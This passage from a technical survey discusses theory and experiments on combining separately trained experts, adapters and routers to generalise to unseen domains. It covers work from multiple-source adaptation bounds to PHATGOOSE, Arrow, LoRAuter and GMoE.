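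The set-up has k known domains. For each domain i, the developer has an expert hᵢ and knows Dᵢ(x), the probability that the domain produces input x. Each expert has an average loss of at most ε on its own domain. The loss must be bounded and convex, meaning the loss of an average answer is never more than the average loss of the separate answers. The correct answer to an input must also be the same in every domain. The new domain is a mixture of the known ones, with unknown weights λ₁ to λₖ. The developer needs neither labelled data from the new domain nor the experts' training data, so the theory suits hospitals that can share a trained model but not patient records.

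### Why fixed weights fail

The obvious way to combine experts is to give each a fixed weight, but this can fail badly even when every expert is perfect on its own domain. Mansour and colleagues give an example with only two possible inputs, a and b. The correct answer is 1 for a and 0 for b. One domain produces only a, and its expert always answers 1. The other produces only b, and its expert always answers 0. Suppose the new domain is an even blend of the two, and the first expert gets weight z and the second 1 − z. The system then answers z to every input, which is wrong by 1 − z on a and by z on b. Its expected absolute error is

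½(1 − z) + ½z = ½,

whatever z is. If 90% of the inputs were a, putting all the weight on the first expert would reduce the error to 10%, but the developer would have to know which domain dominates. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, generalised the example and proved that fixed weights can do badly on other very simple problems too.

The solution is to let the weights depend on the input:

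h(x) = (z₁D₁(x)h₁(x) + … + zₖDₖ(x)hₖ(x)) / (z₁D₁(x) + … + zₖDₖ(x)).

The second domain never produces a, so the first expert gets all the weight on a and the system answers 1. On b it answers 0. The error is zero on every blend, including the even one.

The general proof is short if the developer knows the blend and sets each zᵢ to λᵢ. The denominator is then the probability of x in the new domain. By convexity, the system's loss on x is at most the weighted average of the experts' losses on x. Multiplying by the probability of x cancels the denominator, and adding up over all inputs gives

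loss ≤ λ₁ε₁ + … + λₖεₖ ≤ ε,

where εᵢ is the loss of expert i on its own domain.

Developers rarely know the blend. If they set all the zᵢ equal, the guarantee weakens to kε, and Mansour and colleagues found cases where the loss does grow in proportion to k. For eight experts that each get 5% of inputs wrong, the guarantee is an error of at most 40%. But they also proved that there is a single choice of z that keeps the loss to at most ε plus an arbitrarily small amount on every blend. This z gives the system almost the same loss on each known domain, so its loss is about the same on every blend. One of those blends has z as its weights, and the argument above shows that the loss there is at most about ε.

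The 2008 proof shows that a good z exists but doesn't give a way to find it, and the right z depends on the correct answers. If the developer knows only that the answers are consistent with the experts' low losses, the guaranteed bound on the loss becomes 3ε. Hoffman and colleagues gave the first algorithm for finding z. They also extended the guarantee to cross-entropy, the loss whose exponential is perplexity, and to domains in which the same input has different labels.

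### The weights are a domain posterior

The weight on expert i is zᵢDᵢ(x) divided by its sum over all experts. By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that x came from domain i, if zᵢ is the prior probability of that domain. DEMix's domain posterior has the same form, with the prior πᵢ in place of zᵢ and the probability that expert i assigned to the text so far in place of Dᵢ(x).

The theorem assumes that the developer knows Dᵢ(x) exactly, whereas DEMix uses each expert's own estimate. Estimating the probability of an image or a document is often hard. In *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) avoid doing so by training a classifier to estimate Q(i|x), the probability that input x came from domain i. Bayes' rule gives Dᵢ(x) = Q(i|x)D(x)/Q(i), where D(x) is the probability of x over all the domains. Since D(x) is the same for every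 expert, it cancels, and only the classifier's output is needed. In their experiments, this method did better than estimating Dᵢ(x) directly and needed fewer samples. It also gives a theoretical basis for routers trained to recognise domains, as long as the inputs come from those domains.

For language models, a fixed prior is much less harmful than fixed weights were in the two-input example, because the posterior weights still change with every word. In the earlier DEMix calculation, an equal prior added almost nothing to the loss per token over a long passage. A classifier makes only one decision per input, so it can't spread the added loss over a long sequence, and a poor choice of z can matter much more.

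### A robust gate for language models

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, apply this theory to models that generate text. They freeze a set of experts, each trained on its own dataset, and train a small gate that assigns a weight to each expert for a given text. The system's probability for the text is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. The gate must also keep these averages summing to one over all possible texts.

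The aim is one gate that works for any blend of the datasets. Training is a game in which an opponent shifts weight towards whichever dataset currently gives the gate the highest loss, while the gate adjusts to reduce that loss. Cortes and colleagues measure success by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss per text compared with a perfect model of the blend, in nats (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). They proved that there is a gate whose divergence is at most

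ln(e^ε₁ + … + e^εₖ) − overlap − diversity,

where εᵢ is now the divergence of expert i on its own dataset. The overlap term is large when several experts could have produced the same text, and the diversity term is large when the test blend combines very different datasets.

Suppose there are three experts, each with a divergence of 0.2 on its own data. The first term is 0.2 + ln 3, or about 1.3. If the datasets have no texts in common and the blend is even, the diversity term is ln 3 and the guarantee is 0.2, which is as good as each expert on its own data. If the experts are identical, the overlap term is ln 3 and the guarantee is also 0.2. If the datasets have no texts in common but all the test text comes from one of them, the diversity and overlap terms are both zero and the guarantee is 1.3. The extra 1.1 nats is small for a language model because it is spread over the whole text, adding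 less than 0.01 nats per token to a text of 128 tokens.

Cortes and colleagues also argue that monolithic models have a minimum divergence that gated ones avoid, but the equation behind this argument applies to both designs. For any model, the average divergence from the separate datasets equals its divergence from the blend plus a term for how much the datasets differ. Even a perfect model of the blend therefore diverges from each dataset. The extra term is at most ln k per text for k datasets, which is less than 0.01 nats per token for three datasets and 128 tokens. The gaps in their experiments on real text were about ten times larger or more. Interference during training is a more likely explanation, and it does not limit what a monolithic model can represent.

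They designed their first experiment to create this conflict. In one domain, each number in a sequence is one higher than the last, and in the other it is one lower. The gated system had a lower loss than a monolithic model trained on an equal mix of the two domains, at every test proportion and even when the monolithic model had 1.5 times as many parameters. When the test mix was fairly even, the gated system also did better than monolithic models retrained on the exact test proportions. The retrained models did better when nearly all the test data came from one domain.

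The gate has to read a whole text before weighting the experts, so it cannot directly generate text one word at a time. Cortes and colleagues therefore trained a second router to imitate the gate using only the text so far. They proved that the best such router weights each expert by its posterior probability, which is the principle behind DEMix. On the number sequences, this router did almost as well as the original gate.

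### The test against a monolithic model

The experiments on real text used Wikipedia, source code and educational web pages. The larger test compared three experts of about 1.6 billion parameters each, plus a gate of 2.5 million, with a monolithic model of 4.9 billion. The table shows perplexity, converted from losses in nats per token.

| Experiment | System | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
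| About 20 million parameters | Experts with robust gate | 4.994 | 148 |
| | Mixture-of-experts model trained jointly | 5.080 | 161 |
| | Monolithic | 5.133 | 170 |
| About 4.9 billion parameters | Experts with robust gate | 4.734 | 114 |
| | Monolithic | 4.829 | 125 |

The gated system's perplexity was 9% lower in the larger test. The gap of 0.095 nats is much bigger than the standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.012, so it is not noise. The comparison is also fair in size and running compute. The two systems have the same number of parameters, and they use about the same compute to run because all three experts process every text. The experts probably took less compute to train, because each is a third the size of the monolithic model and trains on only part of the data.

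More surprisingly, all the perplexities are high. Increasing the monolithic model from 20 million to 4.9 billion parameters lowered its perplexity only from 170 to 125. The smallest monolithic model in the DEMix experiments had only 125 million parameters but scored 25.9 on sources it had not trained on. The test text differs and the vocabulary may too, so the comparison is rough, but a model 39 times larger should not do nearly five times worse. In the smaller experiment, each expert trained on 80,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 10 million tokens, which is very little for a language model. The larger models were probably also short of training data.

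The result is therefore decent evidence that separate experts learn faster than a monolithic model when training is brief. It is weaker evidence about well-trained models, especially since DEMix's lead shrank as the monolithic model improved. It is also unclear how much the trained gate contributes. No weighting of the three experts' probabilities for a whole text can beat their plain average by more than ln 3 nats. In the smaller experiment, this is under 0.01 nats per token, compared with a lead of 0.139 over the monolithic model. An untrained equal prior should therefore have captured nearly all of the gain, but the paper does not report that comparison.

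Cortes and colleagues also varied the test proportions in the smaller experiment. The gated system had a lower loss on all seven blends, by between 0.10 and 0.18 nats. Every blend consisted of the same three sources, each making up between one-sixth and one-half of the text. The test therefore measures robustness to changing proportions, but not generalisation to new kinds of text such as court judgments or poems.

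### Outside every blend

Cortes and colleagues state that a modular model is not guaranteed to beat one retrained on all the data. In their example, one expert is trained on texts about cats and another on texts about dogs, while the pooled data also contain articles comparing the two. A monolithic model can learn to write comparisons from those articles, but the gate has no comparison expert to choose. No mixture of cat texts and dog texts contains comparison articles, so the guarantee does not cover them.

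If the two-input example had a third input, c, that neither domain ever produced, both Dᵢ(c) would be zero and the formula for the weights would give zero divided by zero. Mansour and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to each expert's weight, which would give the two experts equal weight on c. The system would then answer ½, but the theory gives no reason to think this is a good answer. Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, so their posterior weights are almost always defined. But these weights only compare the experts with each other, so an expert can get a high weight even when it suits the text poorly.

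If the new domain is close to a blend but not exactly one, the guarantee weakens gradually. In *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) measure closeness by comparing how probable each input is in the new domain and in the nearest blend. In the simplest version, the loss is at most about rε, where r is the largest ratio between the two probabilities. If no input is more than three times as common in the new domain as in the blend, an error of 5% can grow to at most 15%. Other versions use a kind of average ratio, so a few unusual inputs matter less, but they depend on a root of ε and can be much looser when ε is small. All of these bounds become infinite if the new domain contains an input that no known domain can produce.

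Mansour and colleagues also derived a nearly matching lower bound, so a better proof could not improve the guarantee much. An expert that is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs will be wrong on 15% of a new domain where the inputs it gets wrong are three times as common. Low error on the known domains gives no protection against a new domain that consists largely of inputs the experts get wrong.

### What distance-based bounds add

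Another approach is to measure how far apart two domains are from the point of view of the models under study. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz summarise. For a classifier choosing between two labels,

target error ≤ source error + ½ distance + joint error,

plus a sampling term that shrinks as the developer collects more unlabelled data. The source is the training domain and the target is the new one. The distance is twice the largest gap between the domains in how often any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree. The joint error is the total error, over both domains, of the single classifier that does best on the two together.

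Developers can estimate the distance in this bound without labels. They train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, add up its error rates on the two domains, subtract the total from one and double the result. If the domains are indistinguishable, both error rates are 50% and the distance is zero. If the classifier gets only 10% of each domain wrong, the distance is 1.6. A source error of 5% then gives a bound of at least 85%, which is useless because guessing would be wrong only half the time. This method also tends to underestimate the distance in the theorem, so the true bound may be higher.

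Ben-David and colleagues had the same problem when they trained classifiers to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. With book or DVD reviews as the source, the distance alone was well above ½. Still, sources with a larger estimated distance from clothing led to higher error on clothing reviews, so the method seems more useful for choosing between training sources than for promising a particular accuracy. Large neural networks can probably tell almost any two domains apart, which would make the numerical bound even less useful for them.

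With several sources, the relevant distance is between the new domain and a weighted blend of the known ones. A bound based on this distance can stay finite when the bound for weighted experts becomes infinite. Suppose a new hospital's scanner produces slightly brighter images than any in the training data. No known domain could have produced them, so the probability ratio is infinite. But the distance can still be small if brightness does not affect how often the classifiers disagree.

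The two kinds of bound apply to different systems, so they do not show which design is better. Mansour and colleagues' bound covers separately trained experts and does not require their training data. Ben-David and colleagues' bound covers a monolithic model, a single classifier trained on the pooled sources. It also depends on the joint error, which developers cannot measure without labelled data from the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues treated this error as negligible for product reviews because words of praise mean much the same for any product. That assumption would be much riskier if familiar features pointed to different answers in the new domain, as in Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses.

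## Routers that pick modules for an unfamiliar input

The guarantees for weighted experts don't cover inputs that fit no known domain, but a router still has to send those inputs somewhere. Hard routing is the riskiest option because it uses only a few modules.

*Qwen Goes Brrr* (Bazdyrev, Bashtovyi et al., 2026) describes a team's entry in a contest on answering Ukrainian multiple-choice questions from PDF files. Half the score was for the right answer, and the rest was for identifying the supporting document and page. The organisers released 501 practice questions about 41 documents from two domains, and kept a third domain for the hidden test. In one version of the team's system, a language model assigned each question to a domain, and the system then searched only that domain's documents. This version got the team's best score on the public leaderboard, because the model could tell the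 two known domains apart almost perfectly. On the private leaderboard, which included the third domain, the team fell from first place to fifth.

This router chose between sets of documents rather than between modules with their own weights, but a hard router over experts can fail in the same way. With no documents, the team's answering model scored 0.339 on the private test, by getting about two-thirds of the answers right and earning nothing for documents or pages. The full system without the domain classifier scored 0.959, so a question sent to the wrong set of documents loses roughly 0.62, and missorting 2% of questions would lower the total by about 0.012. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter search model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one lowered the total by less, 0.0085. Perfect sorting could have added at most 0.041, because the maximum score is 1. Bazdyrev and colleagues give the ranks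 but not the private score of the version with the classifier, so the actual loss may have been small.

The team's final entry searched all the documents for every question. It scored 0.945 on the public test and 0.960 on the private one, so the third domain did not visibly lower its score. Specialising in the known domains hurt the passage-ranking model as well as the routers. When the team trained that model on the contest's practice questions, the private score fell from 0.959 to 0.948.

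### A router that was right 147 times out of 148

Hard routing can look nearly perfect on known domains. *Multi-Expert Routing for Multi-Domain Low-Resource OCR* (Chen, Ma and Kuo, 2026) describes a system that transcribes historical documents in Manchu, the administrative language of China's Qing empire. It has one expert each for regular script, the semi-cursive script of memorials to the throne, and the running script of manuscripts. A small image classifier picks the expert for each page, and it picked the right one for 147 of 148 test pages. The table gives the percentage of characters each expert got wrong.

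| Test pages | Regular expert | Memorial expert | Running expert | With the router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular script (125 pages) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Memorials (10 pages) | 3.40 | 1.57 | 3.29 | 1.57 |
| Running script (13 pages) | 47.09 | 51.59 | 4.83 | 4.83 |

All 148 pages were in styles that the classifier had trained on, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on a fourth style. The error rates are also somewhat too low, because the researchers chose the three experts by their scores on these same pages, and two of the test sets are very small.

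Most of the regular-script pages used to train an earlier version of the router came from one archive, and few were woodblock prints from another collection. The router sent 7 of the 12 woodblock test pages to the running-script expert, which raised the error on those 12 pages from 0.5% to 4.1%. When the researchers gave each source of regular script equal weight in training, only one page still went to the wrong expert. A router can evidently choose the wrong expert just because a page looks unusual, even if the page is in a known style. This fix required examples of the unusual pages, which nobody has for an unseen domain.

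A router that was unsure about a page could send it to the running-script expert with little risk. In the table, that expert's error rate never exceeds 4.83%, whereas the other two get about half the characters wrong on running script. This router instead always follows its most probable label.

### Choosing adapters token by token

Soft routing relies less on any single module by mixing several, and a router can reduce that reliance further by making many small choices instead of one large one. *Learning to Route Among Specialized Experts for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Muqeeth, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PHATGOOSE, which does both. Unlike routers that learn alongside their experts during pretraining, PHATGOOSE works with adapters that different people have already trained, and nobody has to share training data.

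Each contributor starts by training a LoRA adapter on one task. At every linear layer of the frozen base model, a token arrives as an activation u, which is a list of n numbers. The base model computes Wu and the adapter adds BAu, where A and B are small matrices. The contributor then freezes the adapter too and trains only a gate vector v, for 100 steps on the same data, with the layer's output set to

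Wu + σ(v·u)BAu.

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so training adjusts v to apply the adapter to the activations where it helps. The contributor publishes A, B and v.

To process a new question, the system collects everybody's gate vectors into a router at each layer. The router standardises each gate vector and the token's activation by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then scores each adapter z by

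s_z = (v̄_z · ū) / √n,

where the bars mark standardised vectors. It keeps the two adapters with the highest scores, a and b, and the layer's output becomes

Wu + w_a B_a A_a u + w_b B_b A_b u,

with weights w_a = exp(s_a) / (exp(s_a) + exp(s_b)) and w_b = 1 − w_a.

Suppose the activation has 2,500 numbers and its correlations with the two best gate vectors are 0.04 and 0.02. The scores are the correlations times 50, or 2 and 1, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The router may pick a different pair at the next layer or for the next word. A question about a story could therefore use a summarising adapter in one layer and a question-answering adapter in another, even if no single adapter suits the whole question.

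### Results on held-out tasks

Muqeeth and colleagues tested PHATGOOSE with a 3-billion-parameter version of the T5 language model. They held out tasks rather than domains, which is usually a harder test. One pool had 36 adapters, each trained on one of the datasets used to train T0, an earlier multitask model. The other had 166 adapters trained on FLAN, a larger collection of datasets. They tested both pools on two selections from BIG-bench, a collection of tasks for probing language models. BIG-bench Hard contains 23 tasks on which earlier models did much worse than people, and BIG-bench Lite contains 24 varied ones. They tested only the smaller pool on the tasks that T0's developers had held out, because FLAN includes those tasks.

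| Method | T0 held-out tasks, 36 adapters | BIG-bench Hard, 36 adapters | BIG-bench Lite, 36 adapters | BIG-bench Hard, 166 adapters | BIG-bench Lite, 166 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of one expert | 50.0 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 31.4 | 33.1 |
| Average of all adapters | 45.4 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 34.0 |
| Arrow | 55.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 30.6 | 29.6 |
| Average activation as gate | 50.2 | 33.8 | 35.8 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
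| PHATGOOSE | 56.9 | 34.9 | 37.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 |
| Multitask model | 51.6 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 38.9 | 45.4 |
| Best single adapter overall | 52.8 | 32.3 | 39.9 | 34.6 | 38.6 |
| Oracle | 57.2 | 42.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 46.5 |

The retrieval method compares a question with 1,000 examples from each adapter's training data and uses the adapter with the closest example for the whole question. PHATGOOSE beat it in every comparison, by 2.1 to 6.9 points. The "average activation" method routes by token and layer, as PHATGOOSE does, but its gate vector is just the average activation over an adapter's training examples. It beat retrieval by 0.2 points on the T0 tasks and by 0.9 to 2.9 points on BIG-bench, which is a rough estimate of how much finer routing helps by itself. Training the gate added another 6.7 points on the T0 tasks and 1.1 to 2.1 points on BIG-bench.

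Averaging all the adapters, which involves no routing, was hard to beat on BIG-bench. PHATGOOSE scored 0.4 points below it on BIG-bench Hard with 36 adapters and only 1.0 to 1.3 points above it in the other three BIG-bench tests. On the T0 tasks, PHATGOOSE led by 11.5 points. Choosing adapters well seems to help most when some of them suit the new task, and the oracle row supports this. The oracle uses the adapter that scored best on each test dataset, so it relies on test results that a real system would not have. PHATGOOSE came within 0.3 points of the oracle on the T0 tasks but trailed it by 6 to 11 points on BIG-bench, so the pool often contained much better adapters that the router did not pick.

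A router can also do well with choices that differ from the oracle's. Muqeeth and colleagues found almost no relationship between how closely PHATGOOSE's choices matched the oracle's and how well it performed. On the held-out dataset CB, PHATGOOSE almost never used the oracle's adapter but scored 10% higher than the oracle, apparently because several adapters together did better than any single one.

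How PHATGOOSE compares with multitask training depends on the pool of adapters. With 36 adapters, the monolithic model was T0-3B, trained on the same datasets. PHATGOOSE led by 5.3 points on T0's held-out tasks, tied on BIG-bench Hard and led by 0.7 on BIG-bench Lite. With 166 adapters, the multitask model was FLAN-T5-XL, which led by 3.3 points on BIG-bench Hard and 10.2 on BIG-bench Lite. Muqeeth and colleagues warn against comparing FLAN-T5-XL directly because its training data were different and not public. They used existing multitask models because they lacked the computing power to train their own, so training budgets weren't matched in either comparison. The results show that separately trained adapters can compete with joint training, but not which design generalises better.

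Enlarging the pool from 36 to 166 adapters did not reliably help PHATGOOSE, which gained 0.7 points on BIG-bench Hard and lost 2.1 on BIG-bench Lite. The larger pool did contain better adapters, since the oracle improved by about 3 points on both. PHATGOOSE's scores tended to rise on logical tasks, such as counting objects, and fall on tasks that need particular knowledge, such as questions about Hindu mythology. Muqeeth and colleagues suggest that reasoning benefits from combining many skills, while a factual question needs the one adapter that has memorised the answer, which is harder to find in a larger pool.

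### A router built from the adapters alone

Arrow, which Ostapenko and colleagues introduced in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (2024), doesn't need the small amount of extra training that PHATGOOSE requires from every contributor. A LoRA adapter multiplies each activation by the matrix BA, and Arrow finds the input direction that this matrix amplifies most, known as its first right singular vector. It scores each adapter by the absolute value of the dot product between that direction and the token's activation, then mixes the adapters with the highest scores. As in PHATGOOSE, the choice can differ for every token and layer. Arrow is based on the idea that training on a task makes an adapter respond strongly to activations typical of that task, and Ostapenko and colleagues found evidence that it does.

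On T0's held-out tasks, Arrow was the second-best method that a real system could use, 1.8 points behind PHATGOOSE and 3.5 ahead of T0-3B. With 166 adapters it was the worst method in the table, and it scored 3.0 points lower on BIG-bench Hard and 4.9 lower on BIG-bench Lite than it did with the smaller pool. A strong response from an adapter is probably a noisy sign of relevance. The more adapters there are, the more likely it is that an irrelevant one amplifies a token's activation more than the useful one does. Arrow's results are a reason to test a router with as many adapters as it will have in use.

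### One expert against three hundred tasks

The table's "best single adapter" row is perhaps its strangest. With 36 adapters, using the same one for every question in BIG-bench Lite gave 39.9, better than any router and 3.3 points better than T0-3B. *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similarly surprising result. An expert trained on a single task could beat a model trained on more than 300 tasks, with mean accuracy 3.20% higher on 11 unseen datasets and 1.29% higher on 13 datasets from BIG-bench.

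This is a serious challenge to instruction tuning, which trains one model to follow written instructions across many tasks and is the standard way to prepare a monolithic model for unfamiliar requests. Jang and colleagues argue that separate experts avoid the interference between tasks that joint training causes. But someone still has to choose the right expert. Muqeeth and colleagues identified the best single adapter by comparing all the adapters' average scores on the test datasets, which amounts to tuning on the test. With 36 candidates, the winner may have come out ahead partly by luck. It was also a poor choice elsewhere, scoring 2.6 points below PHATGOOSE on BIG-bench Hard. Jang and colleagues also found that retrieving an expert for each question did worse than an oracle, so the router was missing good experts that were available.

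### Routing by task

A more recent router, LoRAuter, matches each question to known tasks and uses the adapters that did best on them. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes the router, which is designed for public collections, where more than 2,300 adapters exist for one version of Llama 2 alone and their training data are often unavailable. LoRAuter starts with a list of representative tasks, each with a small labelled sample. It tests the adapters on each sample, discarding the weak ones early to save computation, and records the best adapter for each task. For each new question, it computes a numerical representation of the text and picks the tasks whose examples have the closest average representations. It then adds up the outputs of those tasks' adapters, giving more weight to the closer tasks.

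Dhasade and colleagues tested LoRAuter on 48 language tasks, with one adapter trained for each. On tasks with a matching adapter, LoRAuter scored 101.2% of what that adapter scored alone, so mixing in related adapters helped slightly. On tasks without a matching adapter, it beat the strongest earlier method, LoraRetriever, by 5.2 points. LoraRetriever chooses adapters by comparing questions with examples of their training data, and it weights the chosen adapters equally. LoRAuter does both differently, so the 5.2-point gain reflects the combined effect of the two changes.

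LoRAuter did about as well with more than 1,500 adapters from a public website as with the original 48. This is encouraging after Arrow's decline, and it happens because LoRAuter uses labelled samples to filter out irrelevant adapters before any question arrives, and its router compares questions only with the tasks on its list. The drawback is that someone has to choose those tasks. The router still matches a question unlike any of them to the closest ones, much as MoDEM's router sent many "other" questions to specialists.

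### Models that exchange information

Routers can also choose among complete language models. One such system has seven frozen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, including some specialised in mathematics or Chinese. For each question, the router picks three models and selects one of them as the lead model, which writes the answer. At eight points in the network, the lead model receives the internal activations of the other two through a small number of added connections. The developers trained only the router and these connections, which added 3.4% to the total number of parameters.

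They trained the system on parts of five benchmarks and tested it on three others. The table shows accuracy on the three held-out ones.

| System | Pre-algebra | Python problems | Chinese exams | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model overall | 39.7 | 47.3 | 44.8 | 44.0 |
| Best single model for each benchmark | 39.7 | 47.3 | 52.0 | 46.4 |
| Majority vote of all seven | 39.0 | 41.6 | 48.5 | 43.0 |
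| Best earlier router | 39.0 | 48.1 | 52.6 | 46.6 |
| Three models exchanging activations | 39.9 | 48.6 | 55.3 | 47.9 |

The developers report a relative gain of 2.92% over the best earlier router, which is a difference of 1.4 points. Most of the gain comes from the Chinese exams. An equal vote among all seven models did worse than the best single model and took about seven times as long to run, so adding more models does not help unless the system weights them well. Without the exchange of activations, the system's mean fell by about 1.6 points to 46.3, the same as choosing the best single model for each benchmark.

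The three held-out benchmarks closely resemble the training data, which included other school mathematics, other Python problems and another set of Chinese exams. The developers also worried that training and test questions might overlap, so they reran the experiment with different training data that contained no Chinese exams. This time they tested on five benchmarks excluded from the new training data. The system's mean over the five was 52.5, against 51.5 for the best earlier router and 47.6 for the best single model. The earlier router had trained on three of the five, which makes the system's lead slightly more impressive. On the Chinese exams the system scored 54.9, almost as high as before, so its advantage there did not depend on training on similar exams.

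The rerun separates only the router's training data from the test data. The seven frozen models may well have been pretrained on text from these benchmarks. The developers also did not compare the system with a monolithic model of about 21 billion parameters, which would need roughly as much computation as running three of the seven models. The results are good evidence that exchanging information beats picking one model, but they don't show whether a larger monolithic model would do better still.

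### When the answer needs two modules in sequence

All these routers choose or blend modules, which is not enough for some unfamiliar questions. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested adapters on invented facts. One adapter learned who is married to whom, for example that Zint's spouse is Frosk. Another learned where people live, such as Frosk in Narik. On questions such as where Zint's spouse lives, combining the two adapters with Arrow or by simple averaging gave accuracy below 10%. This held for base models from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and prompting the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

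The researchers offer a theoretical explanation, which they prove for a simplified one-layer transformer. An adapter that stores a fact learns to change the output when it detects the activation produced by a particular prompt, such as "the spouse of Zint". The prompt "the home of the spouse of Zint" slightly resembles both stored prompts, so both adapters act at once and the model blends their answers. Neither adapter looks up Frosk and passes the name to the other. Changing the weights given to the adapters only changes the proportions of the blend. Real models have many layers, so in principle one adapter could act early and the other later. But Arrow, which chooses adapters separately at every layer, also failed.

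Adding a third adapter trained directly on the homes of people's spouses improved accuracy, especially in larger models, but the task was then no longer unseen. Even this adapter did not always help, and it did worst when the names and places were all invented, so success also depended on what the base model already knew. The experiment is deliberately artificial, and facts may be harder to combine than skills. Still, the results are consistent with PHATGOOSE's, where performance on knowledge-heavy tasks fell as the pool grew. They also suggest that a router may succeed on a new task because one of its adapters was trained on something very similar.

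### A general model to fall back on

If no module suits the input, the best choice may be to use none of them. An adapter system could do this by using only its frozen base, which is a general model, but PHATGOOSE's router always adds two adapters. In the earlier example, correlations of 0.04 and 0.02 gave weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Correlations of 0.00 and −0.02 would give the same weights, because the formula uses only the difference between the two scores. A token that matches none of the adapters therefore gets as strong an adjustment as one that matches two of them well. The function σ in the gate's training could have switched off an unsuitable adapter, but the system does not use it when answering questions.

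FlexOlmo's router can fall back on the public module. PHATGOOSE's design would allow something similar, such as scaling each adapter's weight by its σ value so that poorly matched adapters have little effect and the base model answers alone. Whether that would help depends on how good the base model is at the new task, and the main PHATGOOSE comparison has no score for the base model without adapters. A base model that has only learned to continue text might gain even from a badly chosen adapter, because almost any adapter would teach it to answer questions. An instruction-tuned base model can already do that, so a badly chosen adapter would help it less and could harm it more.

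## Experts that form inside one network

PHATGOOSE and LoRAuter choose among adapters trained separately on hand-picked tasks. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router and experts learn together, so any specialisation has to emerge during training, without anyone picking a task for each expert.

A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, x. An ordinary layer passes every patch through the same feedforward block. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with N experts and outputs

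f(x) = G₁(x)E₁(x) + … + G_N(x)E_N(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Gᵢ(x) is its weight. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix, turns the results into N probabilities and sets all but the k largest to zero. If six experts get probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 and k is 2, the output is 0.40E₁(x) + 0.25E₂(x), and the other four experts don't run.

A patch trains only the experts that process it. Each expert therefore improves on the kind of patch it receives, and the router learns to send it more patches of that kind. This feedback tends to send nearly all patches or tokens to a few experts, so developers add a load-balancing penalty that pushes the router to spread them more evenly.

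Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners*, used such layers to build GMoE, an image model for unseen domains. (This is a different group from the developers of Branch-Train-Merge.) They started from a 12-block vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and, in each of two later blocks, replaced the feedforward layer with six experts, two of which process each patch. Every expert began as a copy of the layer it replaced, so the experts could diverge only during fine-tuning. The change raised the number of parameters from 21.7 million to 33.8 million but the computation per image by only about 4%.

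GMoE also has an unusual router. Li and colleagues worried that an ordinary one would sort patches by style, because a patch of a clip-art elephant may look more like other clip art than like a photographed elephant. Their cosine router gives each expert a learned vector eᵢ and scores it by

(eᵢ · Wx) / (τ |eᵢ| |Wx|),

where W is a learned matrix and τ is a constant. The score depends only on how well the directions of the two vectors match, not on their lengths. The hope is that each eᵢ comes to represent a visual attribute, such as a large ear, that looks similar in every style.

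### Why the architecture might matter

Li and colleagues justify the design with algorithmic alignment, a theory of how well a network's structure suits a task. Suppose a task breaks into n steps and a network has n parts, one for each step. The alignment value is

n × (the number of examples the hardest step needs),

so, confusingly, a lower value means better alignment. A well-aligned network needs fewer examples because each part has something simple to learn.

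Li and colleagues extended this theory to unseen domains by distinguishing patterns in the training data that also hold in the new domain from patterns that don't. For example, an elephant's trunk and ears identify it in photographs, paintings and sketches, but its grey skin doesn't identify it in line drawings. If the architecture is well aligned with a pattern that holds in the new domain, and the training set is large enough, ordinary training gives a low error there. If it is aligned with the other kind of pattern, the network fails. They demonstrated this on synthetic data with two clues to the right answer, either of which was enough in training. Two small networks with different architectures each learned the clue that suited their structure, and each failed completely once that clue became misleading.

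The theorem requires that, after the first part of the network, no feature value is more than C times as common in the new domain as in the training data, for some fixed C, so every feature value in the new domain must also occur in training. Mansour and colleagues' bound for weighted experts depends on a similar ratio, but for raw inputs. Applying it to features is less restrictive, because a sketch and a photograph share no pixels but may both produce the feature "long nose". Li and colleagues argue that this makes the assumption reasonable for DomainNet's quick drawings.

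Li and colleagues' own results make me doubt that. When they trained GMoE on one DomainNet domain at a time, its accuracy on quick drawings was 66.8% if it had trained on quick drawings and at most 13.9% if it had trained on another domain. Several training domains would cover more features, but a developer can't check the assumption for an unseen domain. The proof also assumes that each part of the network learns from the correct intermediate answers, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is impractical.

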